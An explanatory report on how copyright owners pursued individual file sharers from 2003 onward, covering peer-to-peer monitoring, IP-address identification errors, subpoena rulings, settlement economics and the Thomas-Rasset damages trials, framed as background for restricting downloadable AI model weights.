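# Enforcement Against Individual File Sharers and Its Lessons for Restricting AI Model Weights

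## File sharing and the decision to pursue individuals

File sharing is the exchange of digital files between the computers of ordinary internet users. It became widespread in 1999, when Shawn Fanning, an American college student, released Napster, a free program that let people find songs on one another's computers and copy them. Most of those songs were copyrighted, and the owners had not given permission.

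Between 2003 and 2017, copyright owners tried to stop file sharing by acting against the individuals who did it. American record labels sued them, France set up a state agency that warned them and could refer their cases to a prosecutor, and several large American internet providers sent them milder warnings under a contract with the music and film industries. This history is now relevant to AI models because people can download and keep many of them too.

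### How a peer-to-peer network works

In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers send files directly to one another, so people who download usually also upload. To join, a person installs a program, usually free, that connects their computer to others running compatible software.

The U.S. Supreme Court in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) described how users found and copied files on two large networks of the time. On FastTrack, which the programs Grokster and Kazaa used, a search request went to a "supernode", a computer the software had picked to temporarily index the files on the machines connected to it. The supernode checked its index and could pass the request to other supernodes. If it found the file, it returned the file's location, and the requesting computer copied the file directly from the machine that had it. Some versions of Gnutella, the network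 used by the program Morpheus, had no supernodes, so each computer passed the request to the computers connected to it, which passed it on in turn. On both networks, searches and files bypassed the software company's own computers.

After the download, the software places the new copy in a sharing folder, where other users can download it. Mitch Bainwol, head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the American labels, objected to this before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2003. In *Statement of Mitch Bainwol*, he said that the programs shared a user's files by default, and that only users who found the setting and changed it stopped distributing. He was not a neutral witness, but the court's description of the sharing folder agrees with his. A person who wanted only to listen to a song thus became a distributor of it, often without deciding to. Bainwol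 said that well over five million users were online at any given moment, with well over a billion files on offer.

BitTorrent, which gained ground as the older networks declined, ties uploading to downloading even more closely. It cuts each file into small pieces. A person who wants the file joins the group of computers exchanging it, known as a swarm, and downloads different pieces from different members. The person's computer uploads the pieces it already has while the rest are still arriving. Most people who download a film this way have therefore distributed parts of it before they can watch it.

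Peer-to-peer networks also have lawful uses. Universities, government agencies and libraries use them to store and distribute files, and some musicians have found new audiences there by sharing their recordings for free. The size of the lawful share on the networks of 2003 is less certain. A statistician hired by the film studios and record labels found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted works. Grokster and its co-defendant disputed his method, though they conceded that most downloads infringed copyright.

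### Why uploading is visible and keeping a copy is not

A network of this kind works only if strangers can find out which files a computer offers and the IP address from which to fetch them. An IP address identifies an internet connection at a given moment, not a person, and matching it to a name requires the internet provider's help. But anyone on the network can see the address, including investigators. Cary Sherman, the RIAA's president, told senators that his staff found infringers by logging on and searching like any other user (Sherman 2003, *Statement of Cary Sherman*). Bainwol added that the association's software downloaded a sample of the files and recorded the date, time and address. Investigators could do all this without breaking into a computer or asking a judge for a warrant.

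Investigators can see that a computer offers a file and can download a copy from it, but they cannot see who else has done so. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that these decentralised networks do not reveal which files users copy, or when. Downloading without uploading is even harder to observe, because usually only the computer that supplies the file records the address that received it.

A search of a file-sharing network cannot find an album that someone has downloaded and moved out of the sharing folder, or a disc that one friend has burned for another. American copyright law does not excuse people who make such copies. Bainwol told the senators that users infringe "either by making recordings available for others to copy or by making copies". But the labels could find only the people who made recordings available, and they targeted those people throughout the campaign.

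Much of the copying took place out of the labels' sight. EFF (2008), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the labels in court, cites a May 2007 survey by the market research firm NPD Group in which copying and burning CDs among friends made up 37 percent of all music consumption, more than file sharing. The industry could police almost none of this CD copying. EFF had a strong interest in stressing the point, and such surveys depend on what people choose to admit. But EFF also reports that Bainwol had publicly acknowledged CD copying as a growing problem, more serious than peer-to-peer networks. Some file sharers were by then moving to encrypted programs that connected only small groups of friends, which investigators found much harder to enter. A person could therefore escape enforcement and keep every song by no longer offering songs to strangers.

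### Suing the makers of the software

The labels sued Napster before they sued individual users, filing their case in December 1999, six months after its release. Napster's users copied songs from one another but searched for them through an index on the company's servers, so the company could have blocked infringing files, but it did not do enough to block them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, Napster argued that its service had legitimate uses, such as sampling music before buying it and getting access to songs that users already owned. In February 2001 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the company could still bear secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. Napster closed its service that July. The programs that replaced it had no central index, which made the legal case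 against them much weaker.

On 25 April 2003 Stephen Wilson, a federal trial judge in California, ruled for Grokster and for StreamCast, the maker of Morpheus. Geist (2003), a newspaper column by a Canadian law professor, attributed the outcome to the difference between Napster's centralised system and the decentralised systems of Grokster and StreamCast. The legal news service Out-Law reported that Wilson had compared the two companies to firms that sell video recorders or copy machines. The labels appealed, and the appeals court agreed with Wilson. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result and held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". There was ample evidence of such an object, since StreamCast had courted Napster's former users, neither company had tried to filter out infringing files,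 and both earned more from advertising as use of their software grew.

The 2005 ruling gave the labels strong grounds to sue companies that advertised infringement, but it was less useful against software that had no company behind it. EFF lists eight peer-to-peer businesses that the industry sued after Napster, and notes that the industry won most of the cases but users moved to the next program each time. By 2008 some networks ran on open-source software that did not depend on any vendor. One unemployed developer had written most of BitTorrent.

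### Why the labels turned to users in 2003

The Supreme Court did not reverse Wilson's ruling for more than two years, and in the meantime suing the software makers looked unlikely to work. The labels had already begun to pursue individuals that same April, when they sued four students who ran music search engines on their campus networks. The students settled for between about $12,000 and $17,500 each. In late June the RIAA announced that it would search file-sharing networks for people who offered "substantial" collections and sue hundreds of them, according to an Associated Press story carried by News On 6, *Music companies vow to sue hundreds of Internet users sharing songs* (2003). It filed the first 261 suits on 8 September. CNN Money (2003) reported that day that the defendants had used Kazaa, Grokster, Gnutella, iMesh and Blubster. The people the RIAA had sought to identify by the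 end of the month were offering about 1,000 recordings each on average.

The labels' main reason for pursuing individuals was falling sales. Sherman told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 9 September that American shipments of recorded music had dropped 31 percent in three years. Three weeks later Bainwol gave the fall as 26 percent, from 1.16 billion units in 1999 to 860 million in 2002. Their figures for the world market in 2002 also differ, at $26 billion and $32 billion. Sales had clearly fallen a long way, but the evidence that copying was the cause was weaker. It came largely from surveys in which people who said they were downloading more also said, by about two to one, that they were buying less. These answers make it likely that copying displaced some sales, but they cannot show how much of the fall it caused.

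A second reason for suing users was the lack of other targets. The makers of decentralised software were ahead in court, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 largely shielded internet providers from liability for what their customers did. As the labels understood the bargain, providers would in exchange quickly hand over the names of customers who infringed, and the labels believed this gave them a cheap way to identify users.

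The labels also said they had tried gentler means. They had run advertisements with well-known musicians, and from April 2003 they sent more than four million instant messages warning people on the networks that they were breaking the law. Kazaa then released a version of its program that blocked the messages. At the hearing on 30 September, Bainwol was asked whether suing music lovers might lose the industry its fans. He called the decision "a last resort", according to the U.S. Senate's *Privacy and Piracy* (2003). He said the timing was deliberate, because by then the public knew more about the law and could buy music from a growing number of legal online shops. The claim about shops was only just becoming true, as Apple had opened its store, which sold songs one at a time, that spring.

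The 261 lawsuits came to about one for every 19,000 of the five million people who, by Bainwol's count, were online at any moment. The industry expected the suits to work through publicity, above all through parents who would read about them and talk to their children. Bainwol told the senators that the matter would be "settled over the kitchen table, not in the courtroom". He cited polling in which the share of people who thought trading music files was illegal rose from about a third to about 60 percent after the RIAA announced its plan but before it filed any suits. The polling measured what people believed about the law, not whether they copied less.

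The Supreme Court later gave a strong argument against relying on such suits. It reasoned that when many people use a widely shared product to infringe, it may be impossible to enforce copyright effectively against all of them, and the only practical alternative may be to pursue the distributor. The ruling helped the labels pursue distributors, but they kept suing users too. According to EFF, the RIAA announced suits against another 784 people two days after the ruling.

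Those lawsuits were the first of three large programmes against individual file sharers. The other two used a graduated response, often called "three strikes", in which escalating warnings come before any penalty.

| Programme | Dates | Who acted | What an accused person faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the US record labels | September 2003 to December 2008 | The labels, through the RIAA | A demand for a settlement, or a federal copyright lawsuit |
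| France's graduated response | Law of 2009, with the first warnings in 2010 | A state agency, on reports from rights holders | A series of warnings, then possible prosecution |
| US Copyright Alert System | February 2013 to January 2017 | Internet providers, under a contract with labels and film studios | A series of notices, then minor measures such as a slower connection |

### Model weights

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which the developer produces through training and stores in files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

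People compare model weights with shared music because both are files that anyone can copy perfectly, at almost no cost, and keep at home. A downloaded model keeps working without the developer's help, just as a downloaded song plays without the label's. The developer cannot recall the copies and does not know where they all are. A government that wanted to restrict a model after its release would therefore have to deal with the people who already have it.

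## How a file sharer is found and named

Naming a file sharer takes three steps. A monitoring firm records the IP address of a connection that offers a file, and the internet provider looks up which subscriber had that address at the time. The rights holder then has to judge whether the subscriber is the person who shared the file, since a relative, a guest or a neighbour may have used the same connection. Rights holders can do the first step alone, but they need the provider for the second and, in the United States, usually a court as well.

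### Recording the address

Rights holders hired specialist companies to watch the networks. The American labels most often used MediaSentry, according to EFF, and French rights holders used Trident Media Guard. In 2003, investigators collected IP addresses by searching the networks for songs, as ordinary users did. Massachusetts later ordered MediaSentry to stop conducting investigations without a licence, and Michigan passed a law requiring such firms to have one.

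BitTorrent made the addresses easier to collect. Most swarms depend on a tracker, a server that lists the computers exchanging a particular file and sends the list to newcomers so that they can connect. Any computer can request the list at any time, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* (2025). A monitoring firm can therefore gather addresses from the tracker without exchanging any part of the film.

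A tracker's list is weaker evidence than a download from a listed computer. In *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks*, Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy (2008) found that many firms relied on tracker lists alone on BitTorrent, a method they called "indirect detection". In direct detection, the firm connects to each listed computer, downloads a piece of the file and checks that the piece is genuine.

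Firms probably avoided direct checks because they use far more traffic. The researchers had followed about 55,000 swarms for a month using roughly 2.5 terabytes, and they estimated that direct checks on the same swarms would have taken 25 terabytes. Direct checks also fail when a firewall blocks incoming connections, unless the firm waits for the other computer to connect first. Firms that query trackers too often also risk being noticed. Several trackers blocked the researchers until they slowed their requests. The researchers concluded that firms avoided notice by leaving most swarms alone and concentrating on new, popular releases.

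### Infringement notices for printers

The researchers discovered the weakness of tracker lists by accident while studying BitTorrent for another purpose in August 2007. Their software contacted the trackers of 55,523 swarms from 13 points on the university's network, repeating each request every 15 minutes. It joined the lists but never uploaded or downloaded any part of a file. The university still received 206 copyright infringement notices about the machines running the software. The notices came from several monitoring firms and covered films, television, music, software and books.

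In May 2008 the team repeated the measurement on 27,545 swarms and received 281 notices, again without sharing anything. This time they also tried to frame other devices. Some trackers let a computer give an address other than its own when it joins a swarm, a feature meant for people who connect through an intermediary. The researchers used this feature to enter the addresses of three printers, a wireless access point and a desktop computer that they controlled, none of which was sharing files. The printers attracted nine notices, the desktop five and the access point four.

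Those 18 notices were a small part of the 281 because few trackers accepted a substitute address, so the framed addresses appeared in only 5.2 percent of the swarms. The other 263 notices concerned the machines that had sent the requests.

The experiment showed that firms were sending accusations without checking whether anyone had shared a file, but it did not measure how many ordinary notices were wrong. The researchers had put their own machines on the lists, which people who do not share files have little reason to do, so the share of false notices among the general public was probably far below the experiment's 100 percent. The notices were also only warnings that did not demand money, and a firm preparing a lawsuit may have checked more carefully. The RIAA, for example, said its practice on Gnutella was to download from the suspected user and verify the contents.

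A tracker's list can also be wrong because it is out of date. The researchers described a man who shares a film in a café and closes his laptop without quitting the program. The café's network reassigns his address to the next customer while the tracker still lists it. If a monitoring firm requests the list at that moment, it records her as the sharer. This could happen on the university networks of the time, where an address could pass to a new user after 30 minutes and trackers might wait at least as long before removing a computer that had stopped contacting them. How often it happened is unknown.

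### Getting a name from the provider

Many home connections get a new address from time to time, so the provider needs its log to see who had a given address at a given minute. An inaccurate clock or a misread time zone can lead to the wrong household.

Some providers also have too few addresses, so they assign the same one to many customers at once. To tell these customers apart, the provider needs to know which port (a numbered channel within the address) the connection used. If the monitoring firm did not record the port, or the provider did not log it, the match identifies only a group of customers.

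In the United States, the labels at first obtained names without suing anyone. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets a copyright owner ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering a provider to identify an alleged infringer. The owner files the proposed subpoena, a notice describing the infringement, and a sworn statement that it will use the name only to protect its copyright. If the papers are complete, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and no judge reviews the evidence.

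The RIAA served a subpoena on the internet provider Verizon in July 2002, seeking the name of a subscriber who was offering about 800 sound files. Verizon refused to comply, and also refused a second subpoena for another customer. A trial judge ordered it to comply with both. On 19 December 2003 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reversed those orders in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc.* (2003).

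The judges based this result on the wording of the law, which requires a valid request to include a notice identifying material for the provider to remove or block. A provider can do this when a customer has stored a song on its servers, but in file sharing the song is on the customer's own computer and the provider only carries the traffic, so it has nothing to remove. Without a valid notice, the clerk had no power to issue the subpoena.

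The RIAA replied that Verizon could block access to the songs by closing the customer's account. The court answered that Congress had listed blocking material and closing accounts as separate remedies. The RIAA also argued that a notice need only "substantially" include the required details, but the judges read this as excusing small errors such as a misspelled name, not the absence of any material to remove. Because the statute's wording settled the case, they did not rule on Verizon's argument that the procedure violated the constitutional right to anonymous speech.

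By then clerks had issued more than 3,000 subpoenas, according to EFF, and the labels had used the names to bring more than 400 lawsuits and settle with hundreds of other people. None of those who settled got their money back. After the ruling, the labels turned to John Doe lawsuits, in which the plaintiff sues an unnamed defendant, identified only by an IP address, and asks a judge for permission to subpoena the provider. The ruling therefore made names slower and more expensive to obtain, and gave subscribers a chance to object before a judge. In the European Union, privacy law also limits when anyone may match addresses to names.

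Rights holders kept trying the cheaper route because the ruling did not bind courts in other parts of the country. A second appeals court agreed with the ruling in 2005. In 2014, the music company BMG and its enforcement contractor Rightscorp sought the names of 30,000 customers of the provider CBeyond in the same way, according to *Court Slams Brakes on DMCA Subpoena Use to Expose Alleged Movie Pirates*, published by TorrentFreak, a news site that covers file sharing.

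In April 2023 a court clerk in Hawaii issued a subpoena for the names of the Cox subscribers behind 29 IP addresses, at the request of Capstone Studios, co-owner of the film *Fall*. Cox told its customers, and one wrote to the court that he had not downloaded the film and that, on receiving the subpoena, he had realised his wireless router had no password. Nobody else objected, and Cox gave Capstone the other 28 names. A judge considered whether the subpoena was valid only because this customer had written. The magistrate judge then found it invalid on a ground neither side had raised, the same one used in the Verizon case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2025.

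### Wrong names and deleted logs

Providers also make mistakes when they search their records. EFF describes Lee Thao of Wisconsin, whom the labels sued although he was not the provider's customer at the time of the alleged sharing. His old cable modem was still registered in his name. In the first round of lawsuits, the labels accused Sarah Ward, a grandmother in Massachusetts, of sharing rap music with Kazaa, which ran only on Windows. She used a Macintosh, and the RIAA withdrew the case. The RIAA also sued Gertrude Walton of West Virginia months after she died.

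EFF chose these cases to discredit the campaign, and a few examples among tens of thousands of accused people cannot show how often the labels accused the wrong person. Settlements are also poor evidence that the labels had found the right person, because many people paid to avoid the higher cost of a lawyer.

A provider cannot identify a subscriber once it has deleted its logs. Comcast, a large American provider, keeps its address assignment logs for 180 days, according to TorrentFreak's *Film Companies “Piggyback” on Other Lawsuits to Unmask BitTorrent Pirates* (2026). Within that time, a rights holder has to record the address, file a lawsuit and get its request to Comcast. Some networks keep no records at all. EFF reports that the University of Central Arkansas designed its network to change addresses constantly without logging them, so the university could not identify a user even in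 response to a valid subpoena.

In 2026 Capstone and other film companies found a way to get subscribers' names after the deadline. Their lawyer had a set of IP addresses that were too old for Comcast's logs. Strike 3 Holdings, an adult film company that filed over 4,000 cases in 2025 by TorrentFreak's count, had already sued over the same addresses, so the film companies asked the court to make Comcast hand over the names it had given Strike 3. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung refused in April because he saw no evidence that Comcast still had them. In June the lawyer submitted a statement that Comcast keeps litigation documents longer than its address logs, and Chung granted the request. Courts allowed such requests in at least four lawsuits.

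The borrowed name may belong to the wrong person. In some of the cases, weeks had passed between the two alleged infringements, and Comcast could have assigned the address to another customer in that time. The film companies answered that part of the peer ID, a code that the BitTorrent program sends to other computers, also matched. TorrentFreak examined one such code and found that all but its last three characters only identified the version of the program. The program also usually creates a new code each time it starts. The match is therefore weak evidence that both records came from the same household.

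### From the subscriber to the person

Even a correct match yields only the name of the person who pays the bill. In the leading American case, Cobbler Nevada, which owned the film *The Cobbler*, traced several downloads to an address in Oregon. It filed a John Doe lawsuit, and Comcast identified the subscriber as Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. After a phone call with Gonzales, the company's lawyer concluded that he was probably not the infringer, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit finds no Copyright Infringement by Owner of Infringing IP Address* (2018).

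In November 2015 Cobbler Nevada sued him anyway, as the only defendant. It relied on the facts that he was the subscriber and had not responded to more than 400 notices. The trial court dismissed the claims and ordered the company to pay more than $17,000 towards his legal fees.

The Ninth Circuit upheld both decisions in August 2018. The court wrote that identifying the subscriber "solves only part of the puzzle", because several people and devices may share an address, in a passage quoted in *IP Address Subscriber Isn’t Liable for Copyright Infringement by Users* on Eric Goldman's blog. A plaintiff must allege something more that points to the subscriber as the infringer. The judges also rejected the company's other argument, that Gonzales was liable for failing to police his connection, since he had done nothing to encourage the copying. If they had accepted it, anyone who let a guest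 use their wireless network would have risked a lawsuit.

After the decision, rights holders could still use an IP address to obtain a name, but the name alone was not enough for the next step. A careful plaintiff therefore has to look for further evidence, such as who lives in the home, and that evidence becomes harder to find with time. EFF describes a college student in Florida whom the labels sued over downloads made two to three years earlier on a computer she had shared with three roommates. The computer no longer existed.

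### What happens to 1,000 addresses

To see how the errors combine, suppose a monitoring firm logs 1,000 different addresses that appear to be sharing a film, and the film's owner asks the internet providers for the name behind each one. All the rates in the table are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. Piatek and colleagues showed that false notices occur but did not estimate how often.

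| Condition | Assumed rate | Addresses still on course for a correct name |
|---|---|---|
| The firm logs the address | – | 1,000 |
| The connection really was sharing the film at the logged time | 95% | 950 |
| The provider still has its log and answers | 80% | 760 |
| The provider picks the right subscriber | 98% | 745 |
| The subscriber is the person who shared the film | 70% | 521 |

The providers supply names for 80 percent of the addresses, including those the firm logged in error, so the film's owner receives 800 names. Of these, 521 (about 65 percent) are correct. The other 279 people did not share the film. In 40 cases the connection had shared nothing, in 15 the provider identified the wrong customer, and in 224 someone else had used the subscriber's connection.

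The last assumption, that the subscriber is the sharer in 70 percent of cases, matters most. If the firm checked every address by downloading from it, and this raised the first rate from 95 to 99 percent, the number of correct names would rise only from 521 to 543. If the subscriber were the sharer in 50 percent of cases, the number would fall to 372, and at 90 percent it would rise to 670. Better monitoring technology therefore does little to help, because most of the wrong names come from shared homes and shared connections.

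Expired logs, by contrast, reduce the number of names without changing the share that are correct. If the owner waited so long that providers could supply names for only 20 percent of the addresses, it would receive 200 names, about 130 of them correct, which is still 65 percent. Deleting logs thus protects most of the people the monitoring firm recorded, guilty and innocent alike.

### What monitoring misses

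The 1,000 addresses in the example all came from a public network, but much copying takes place elsewhere. An unauthorised streaming site sends films from its own servers, and its viewers normally upload nothing, so a firm has no public list of viewers to request. TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* reports that such sites now account for most online piracy, while lawsuits still mainly target BitTorrent users because they are easy to track. The people who are sued are therefore not representative of everyone who infringes.

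Private transfers are equally hard to observe. Surveys that EFF cited in 2008 suggested that as many as a quarter of downloaders exchanged files by instant message or email, and that a fifth had copied music directly from another person's player. Some networks, such as Freenet, encrypt files and pass them through several computers, so an investigator who receives a song cannot tell who first offered it.

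Monitoring cannot find a copy that a person keeps without sharing it. To find it, an investigator would have to examine the computer itself, so the rights holder would first need to know whose computer to examine.

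## Lawsuits against users: the American record labels, 2003 to 2008

The labels filed their first 261 lawsuits on 8 September 2003 as a warning to everyone else on the networks. HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication, quoted Bainwol as saying that the labels wanted "to send a strong message that the illegal distribution of copyrighted works has consequences". *Music industry sues swappers* (La Monica, 2003) reported Sherman as saying that "nobody likes playing the heavy" but that the industry had to act when people were regularly stealing its product.

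RIAA spokesman Jonathan Lamy said the association was pursuing only "proven, egregious offenders". EFF (2003) replied that Sherman had admitted making no informal contact with the defendants before suing them. Sherman also said, however, that virtually all of them had received an instant message warning them to stop. "Proven" was too strong, since the 261 defendants included Sarah Ward, the Macintosh owner whose case the labels withdrew.

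### The amnesty offer

On the day of the first suits, the RIAA also offered an amnesty called Clean Slate. It promised not to sue file sharers who deleted the music they had copied and signed a notarised affidavit promising to stop. The offer excluded anyone the RIAA was already investigating, and applicants had no way to find out whether that included them.

The promise also did little to protect applicants, because the RIAA owned no copyrights. As EFF pointed out, the labels, songwriters and music publishers could still sue people who signed, and the RIAA reserved the right to hand over their details in response to a valid subpoena. Applicants therefore gave up their anonymity, their main protection, and got no release from the companies that could sue them.

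Three weeks later, the RIAA's *64 Individuals Agree To Settlements In Copyright Infringement Cases* (2003) reported 838 signed affidavits. Only 270 more people had signed by April 2004, when the RIAA closed the programme. By then Eric Parke had sued the RIAA for false advertising.

After Senator Norm Coleman criticised the first suits, the labels began writing to people before suing them. In October 2003 they sent 204 letters offering to settle. About six in ten recipients settled, for an average of $3,000, and the labels sued the other 80.

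### One case from filing to payment

After the Verizon ruling of December 2003, the labels had to sue to learn a file sharer's name. On 21 January 2004, the RIAA announced the first 532 John Doe cases. *Meet John Doe*, published in the Village Voice in early 2005, is an account by one of the people sued this way.

The labels had sued the writer and others in a single John Doe case. In October 2004, the writer's former internet provider sent notice that the RIAA had subpoenaed the names of 100 John Does, including the writer's.

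Ray Beckerman, a lawyer who defended people against the labels, described this stage on his blog, Recording Industry vs. The People (2008). He strongly opposed the campaign, but his outline of the procedure agrees with the court records. The labels filed each case near the provider's headquarters, which could be thousands of miles from the defendants' homes, and asked the judge for the subpoena without telling the defendants. Defendants learned of the case only when the provider wrote to them. They received the judge's order and the subpoena but not the complaint. They had between a few days and two weeks to object, and needed a lawyer who could practise in that distant court to do so.

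Once the labels had a subscriber's name, they usually dropped the John Doe case and sent a letter demanding a settlement. According to Beckerman, the usual price was $3,750, and the RIAA would not negotiate it. The Village Voice writer knew a copyright lawyer who agreed to help for free. He called the RIAA's settlement centre and dealt with a trained staff member rather than another lawyer. "It feels like they're doing a volume business," he told the writer. The writer deleted the shared folder, promised not to download again, acknowledged that illegal downloading was wrong and agreed to pay several thousand dollars.

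If a subscriber did not settle, the labels filed a new case against the subscriber by name in their home district. They attached to the complaint a long list of all the songs in the person's shared folder and a short list of the songs that investigators said they had downloaded from it. The labels claimed damages only for the short list, which kept the cases simple to prove and still left very large sums at stake.

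### Why almost everyone settled

A copyright owner in the United States can choose to claim statutory damages, a sum per work that requires no proof of loss. Congress last raised the amounts in 1999. The minimum is normally $750 per work, and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The plaintiff decides how many works to sue over, and a jury or judge picks a figure within the range.

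Cecilia Gonzalez, a mother of five in Chicago, refused to settle. The labels said she had nearly 2,500 downloaded songs and sued her over 30. She argued that she was sampling music before buying it, but in January 2005 a judge ruled against her without a trial and set damages at the minimum, $22,500. The labels had told her they would not accept less than $3,000 to settle. She had recently lost her job as a secretary, which paid little more than $22,500 a year.

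Minimum damages alone made fighting a bad financial choice for most defendants. If the labels sued over 24 songs and offered to settle for $3,750, a defendant who lost in court would normally owe at least $750 per song, or $18,000. Even with a free lawyer, fighting would have a lower expected cost than settling only if the chance of losing was below about 21 percent ($3,750 divided by $18,000).

Lawyers rarely worked for free. The labels sued Debbie Foster in 2004 and lost, and the court set her reasonable legal fees at $68,685. Even a defendant who was certain to win would have lost money by fighting unless the court ordered the labels to pay the lawyer, and no court did so until Foster's case in July 2007. Ignoring the lawsuit was no safer, because when a defendant did not appear, the labels asked for a default judgment of $750 for each song on the short list and usually got it.

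The Associated Press's *Music industry drops effort to sue song swappers* (2008) reported that virtually all defendants settled, for about $3,500 on average, because of the cost of a defence. Innocent subscribers therefore faced nearly the same choice as guilty ones, which was to settle or pay for a defence.

### How many people the labels pursued

The campaign began with 261 suits and eventually reached between 30,000 and 35,000 people, but nobody outside the industry had an exact count after February 2006, when the RIAA stopped publishing monthly figures. The highest estimate comes from *Music Industry to Abandon Mass Suits* (McBride and Smith, 2008), the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news of the campaign's end.

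| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2003 | 261 | Lawsuits against named people |
| End of 2004 | 7,437 | All lawsuits so far, most of them against John Does |
| End of 2005 | 16,087 | All lawsuits so far |
| February 2006 | 17,587 | People sued, in the last of the RIAA's monthly counts |
| October 2007 | at least 30,000 | People sued, according to news reports |
| September 2008 | at least 30,000 | People whom the labels sued, settled with or threatened, according to EFF |
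| December 2008 | about 35,000 | People against whom the industry had "opened legal proceedings", according to McBride and Smith |

In early 2005 Lamy told The Village Voice that 8,100 of about 8,400 suits had begun against John Does. The totals are therefore partly counts of IP addresses, some of which the labels may never have matched to a person. About 1,700 of those cases had settled by then, though many were only a few months old.

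In April 2007 the RIAA said its members had sued more than 18,000 people, but later totals jump to 30,000. The later totals are plausible, because the labels filed about 720 suits a month during 2005 and at that pace would have passed 30,000 in the summer of 2007. The 18,000 figure was probably a safe minimum. However, the later totals mix lawsuits with threats of lawsuits in unknown proportions.

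### Letters through universities

On 28 February 2007 the RIAA began a separate campaign to get settlements from students, usually without going to court. It sent letters to universities and asked them to forward each one to the student who had used a particular IP address. The labels threatened to seek at least $750 per song and offered to settle for about $3,000 if the student paid within 20 days. Students could pay by credit card on a website. If they did nothing, the labels filed a John Doe lawsuit.

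Within a year the RIAA had sent more than 5,400 letters to 160 institutions. Because the labels had not yet filed a lawsuit, the universities had no legal duty to forward the letters. Most seem to have forwarded them anyway, perhaps thinking students were better off with the lower price. The universities of Wisconsin, Maine and Kansas refused. Stanford forwarded them and also charged students for the complaints it received, starting at $100 for reconnection and rising to $1,000 for a third offence.

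Cases at George Washington University give an idea of how many addresses led to a lawsuit. The RIAA identified 19 addresses there in autumn 2007 and subpoenaed the university for the names, according to *RIAA sues student, alumnus* (2009) in the student newspaper, The GW Hatchet. It received information on nine students, gave them the chance to settle and dropped the John Doe case in May 2008. In December it sued the two who had not settled.

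Some judges resisted the campus cases. In Virginia, Judge Walter Kelley refused to let the labels seek the names of students at the College of William & Mary because he saw no legal basis for the request. In New Mexico, a magistrate judge told the RIAA to work out a way for the state university to warn students before it revealed their names. Most judges, however, routinely granted such requests.

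### Many defendants in one lawsuit

The labels sued many John Does in one case, sometimes several hundred, which let them pay a single filing fee and write one set of papers. Annalee Newitz, a policy analyst at EFF, told The Village Voice that this let them add a name at no extra cost, even when unsure that the person had infringed. The federal court rules let a plaintiff join defendants only if the claims arise from the same event or series of events. The labels' defendants had typically used the same internet provider but were otherwise unconnected.

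In November 2004 a federal court in Austin, Texas, ruled in *Fonovisa v. Does 1-41* that the labels had improperly joined the defendants and ordered them to stop doing so. EFF also helped persuade courts in northern California to require separate suits, but the labels kept filing group cases elsewhere. Three judges in Manhattan rejected similar challenges in 2006, and a judge later rejected an objection from Oklahoma State University students who cited the Texas order.

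Appeals courts had little chance to rule on the objection to group suits. A defendant could not immediately appeal an order allowing a subpoena, and the labels usually dropped the John Doe case once they had the names, before there was a final judgment to appeal. The objection raised the labels' costs in a few courts but did not stop group suits nationally.

### Jammie Thomas-Rasset

Two defendants, Jammie Thomas-Rasset in Minnesota and Joel Tenenbaum in Massachusetts, took their cases to a jury. The damages against them changed repeatedly as the cases went on.

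| Defendant | Decision | Per song | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas-Rasset (24 songs) | First jury, October 2007 | $9,250 | $222,000 |
| | Second jury, June 2009 | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| | Judge's reduction | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| | Third jury, November 2010 | $62,500 | $1,500,000 |
| | Judge's reduction | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| | Appeals court, September 2012 | $9,250 | $222,000 |
| Tenenbaum (30 songs) | Jury, July 2009 | $22,500 | $675,000 |
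| | Judge's reduction, 2010 | $2,250 | $67,500 |
| | Appeals court, September 2011 | $22,500 | $675,000, subject to review |
| | New judge, August 2012 | $22,500 | $675,000 |
| | Appeals court, June 2013 | $22,500 | $675,000 |

In 2005 MediaSentry found a Kazaa user named "tereastarr" offering more than 1,700 music files. Its investigators took screenshots of the list, downloaded samples and sent the user two warnings by instant message. The user's internet provider, Charter Communications, matched the IP address to Thomas-Rasset. The RIAA wrote to her, settlement talks failed, and the labels sued her in 2006.

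The evidence against Thomas-Rasset was much stronger than an IP address alone, as the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012) recounts. She admitted at trial that she regularly used the name "tereastarr" on other accounts. After investigators notified her, she replaced her computer's hard drive, and the new one did not contain the songs. She testified that she had never heard of Kazaa, but she had written a college paper on the legality of Napster. At the second trial she suggested for the first time that her children or a former boyfriend might have shared the files.

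The judge, Michael Davis, threw out the first verdict because he decided he had misinstructed the jury on the law. The second jury's award was more than eight times as large. Davis called it shocking and offered the labels a choice, known as a remittitur, between a reduced award of $54,000 and a new trial on damages. They chose the new trial. When the third jury also awarded more than a million dollars, Davis again cut the sum to $54,000, this time ruling that the Constitution allowed no more. That came to $2,250 per song, three times the legal minimum.

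The labels appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest. They asked for the first jury's $222,000 rather than the third jury's $1.5 million because they hoped for a ruling that Davis's original instruction had been right. The court awarded the $222,000 but did not issue that ruling. It applied a 1919 Supreme Court test, under which statutory damages are unconstitutional only if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The judges noted that $9,250 was near the bottom of the range Congress had set for wilful infringement, and that three times the minimum was a limit Congress had chosen in other laws, not a constitutional rule.

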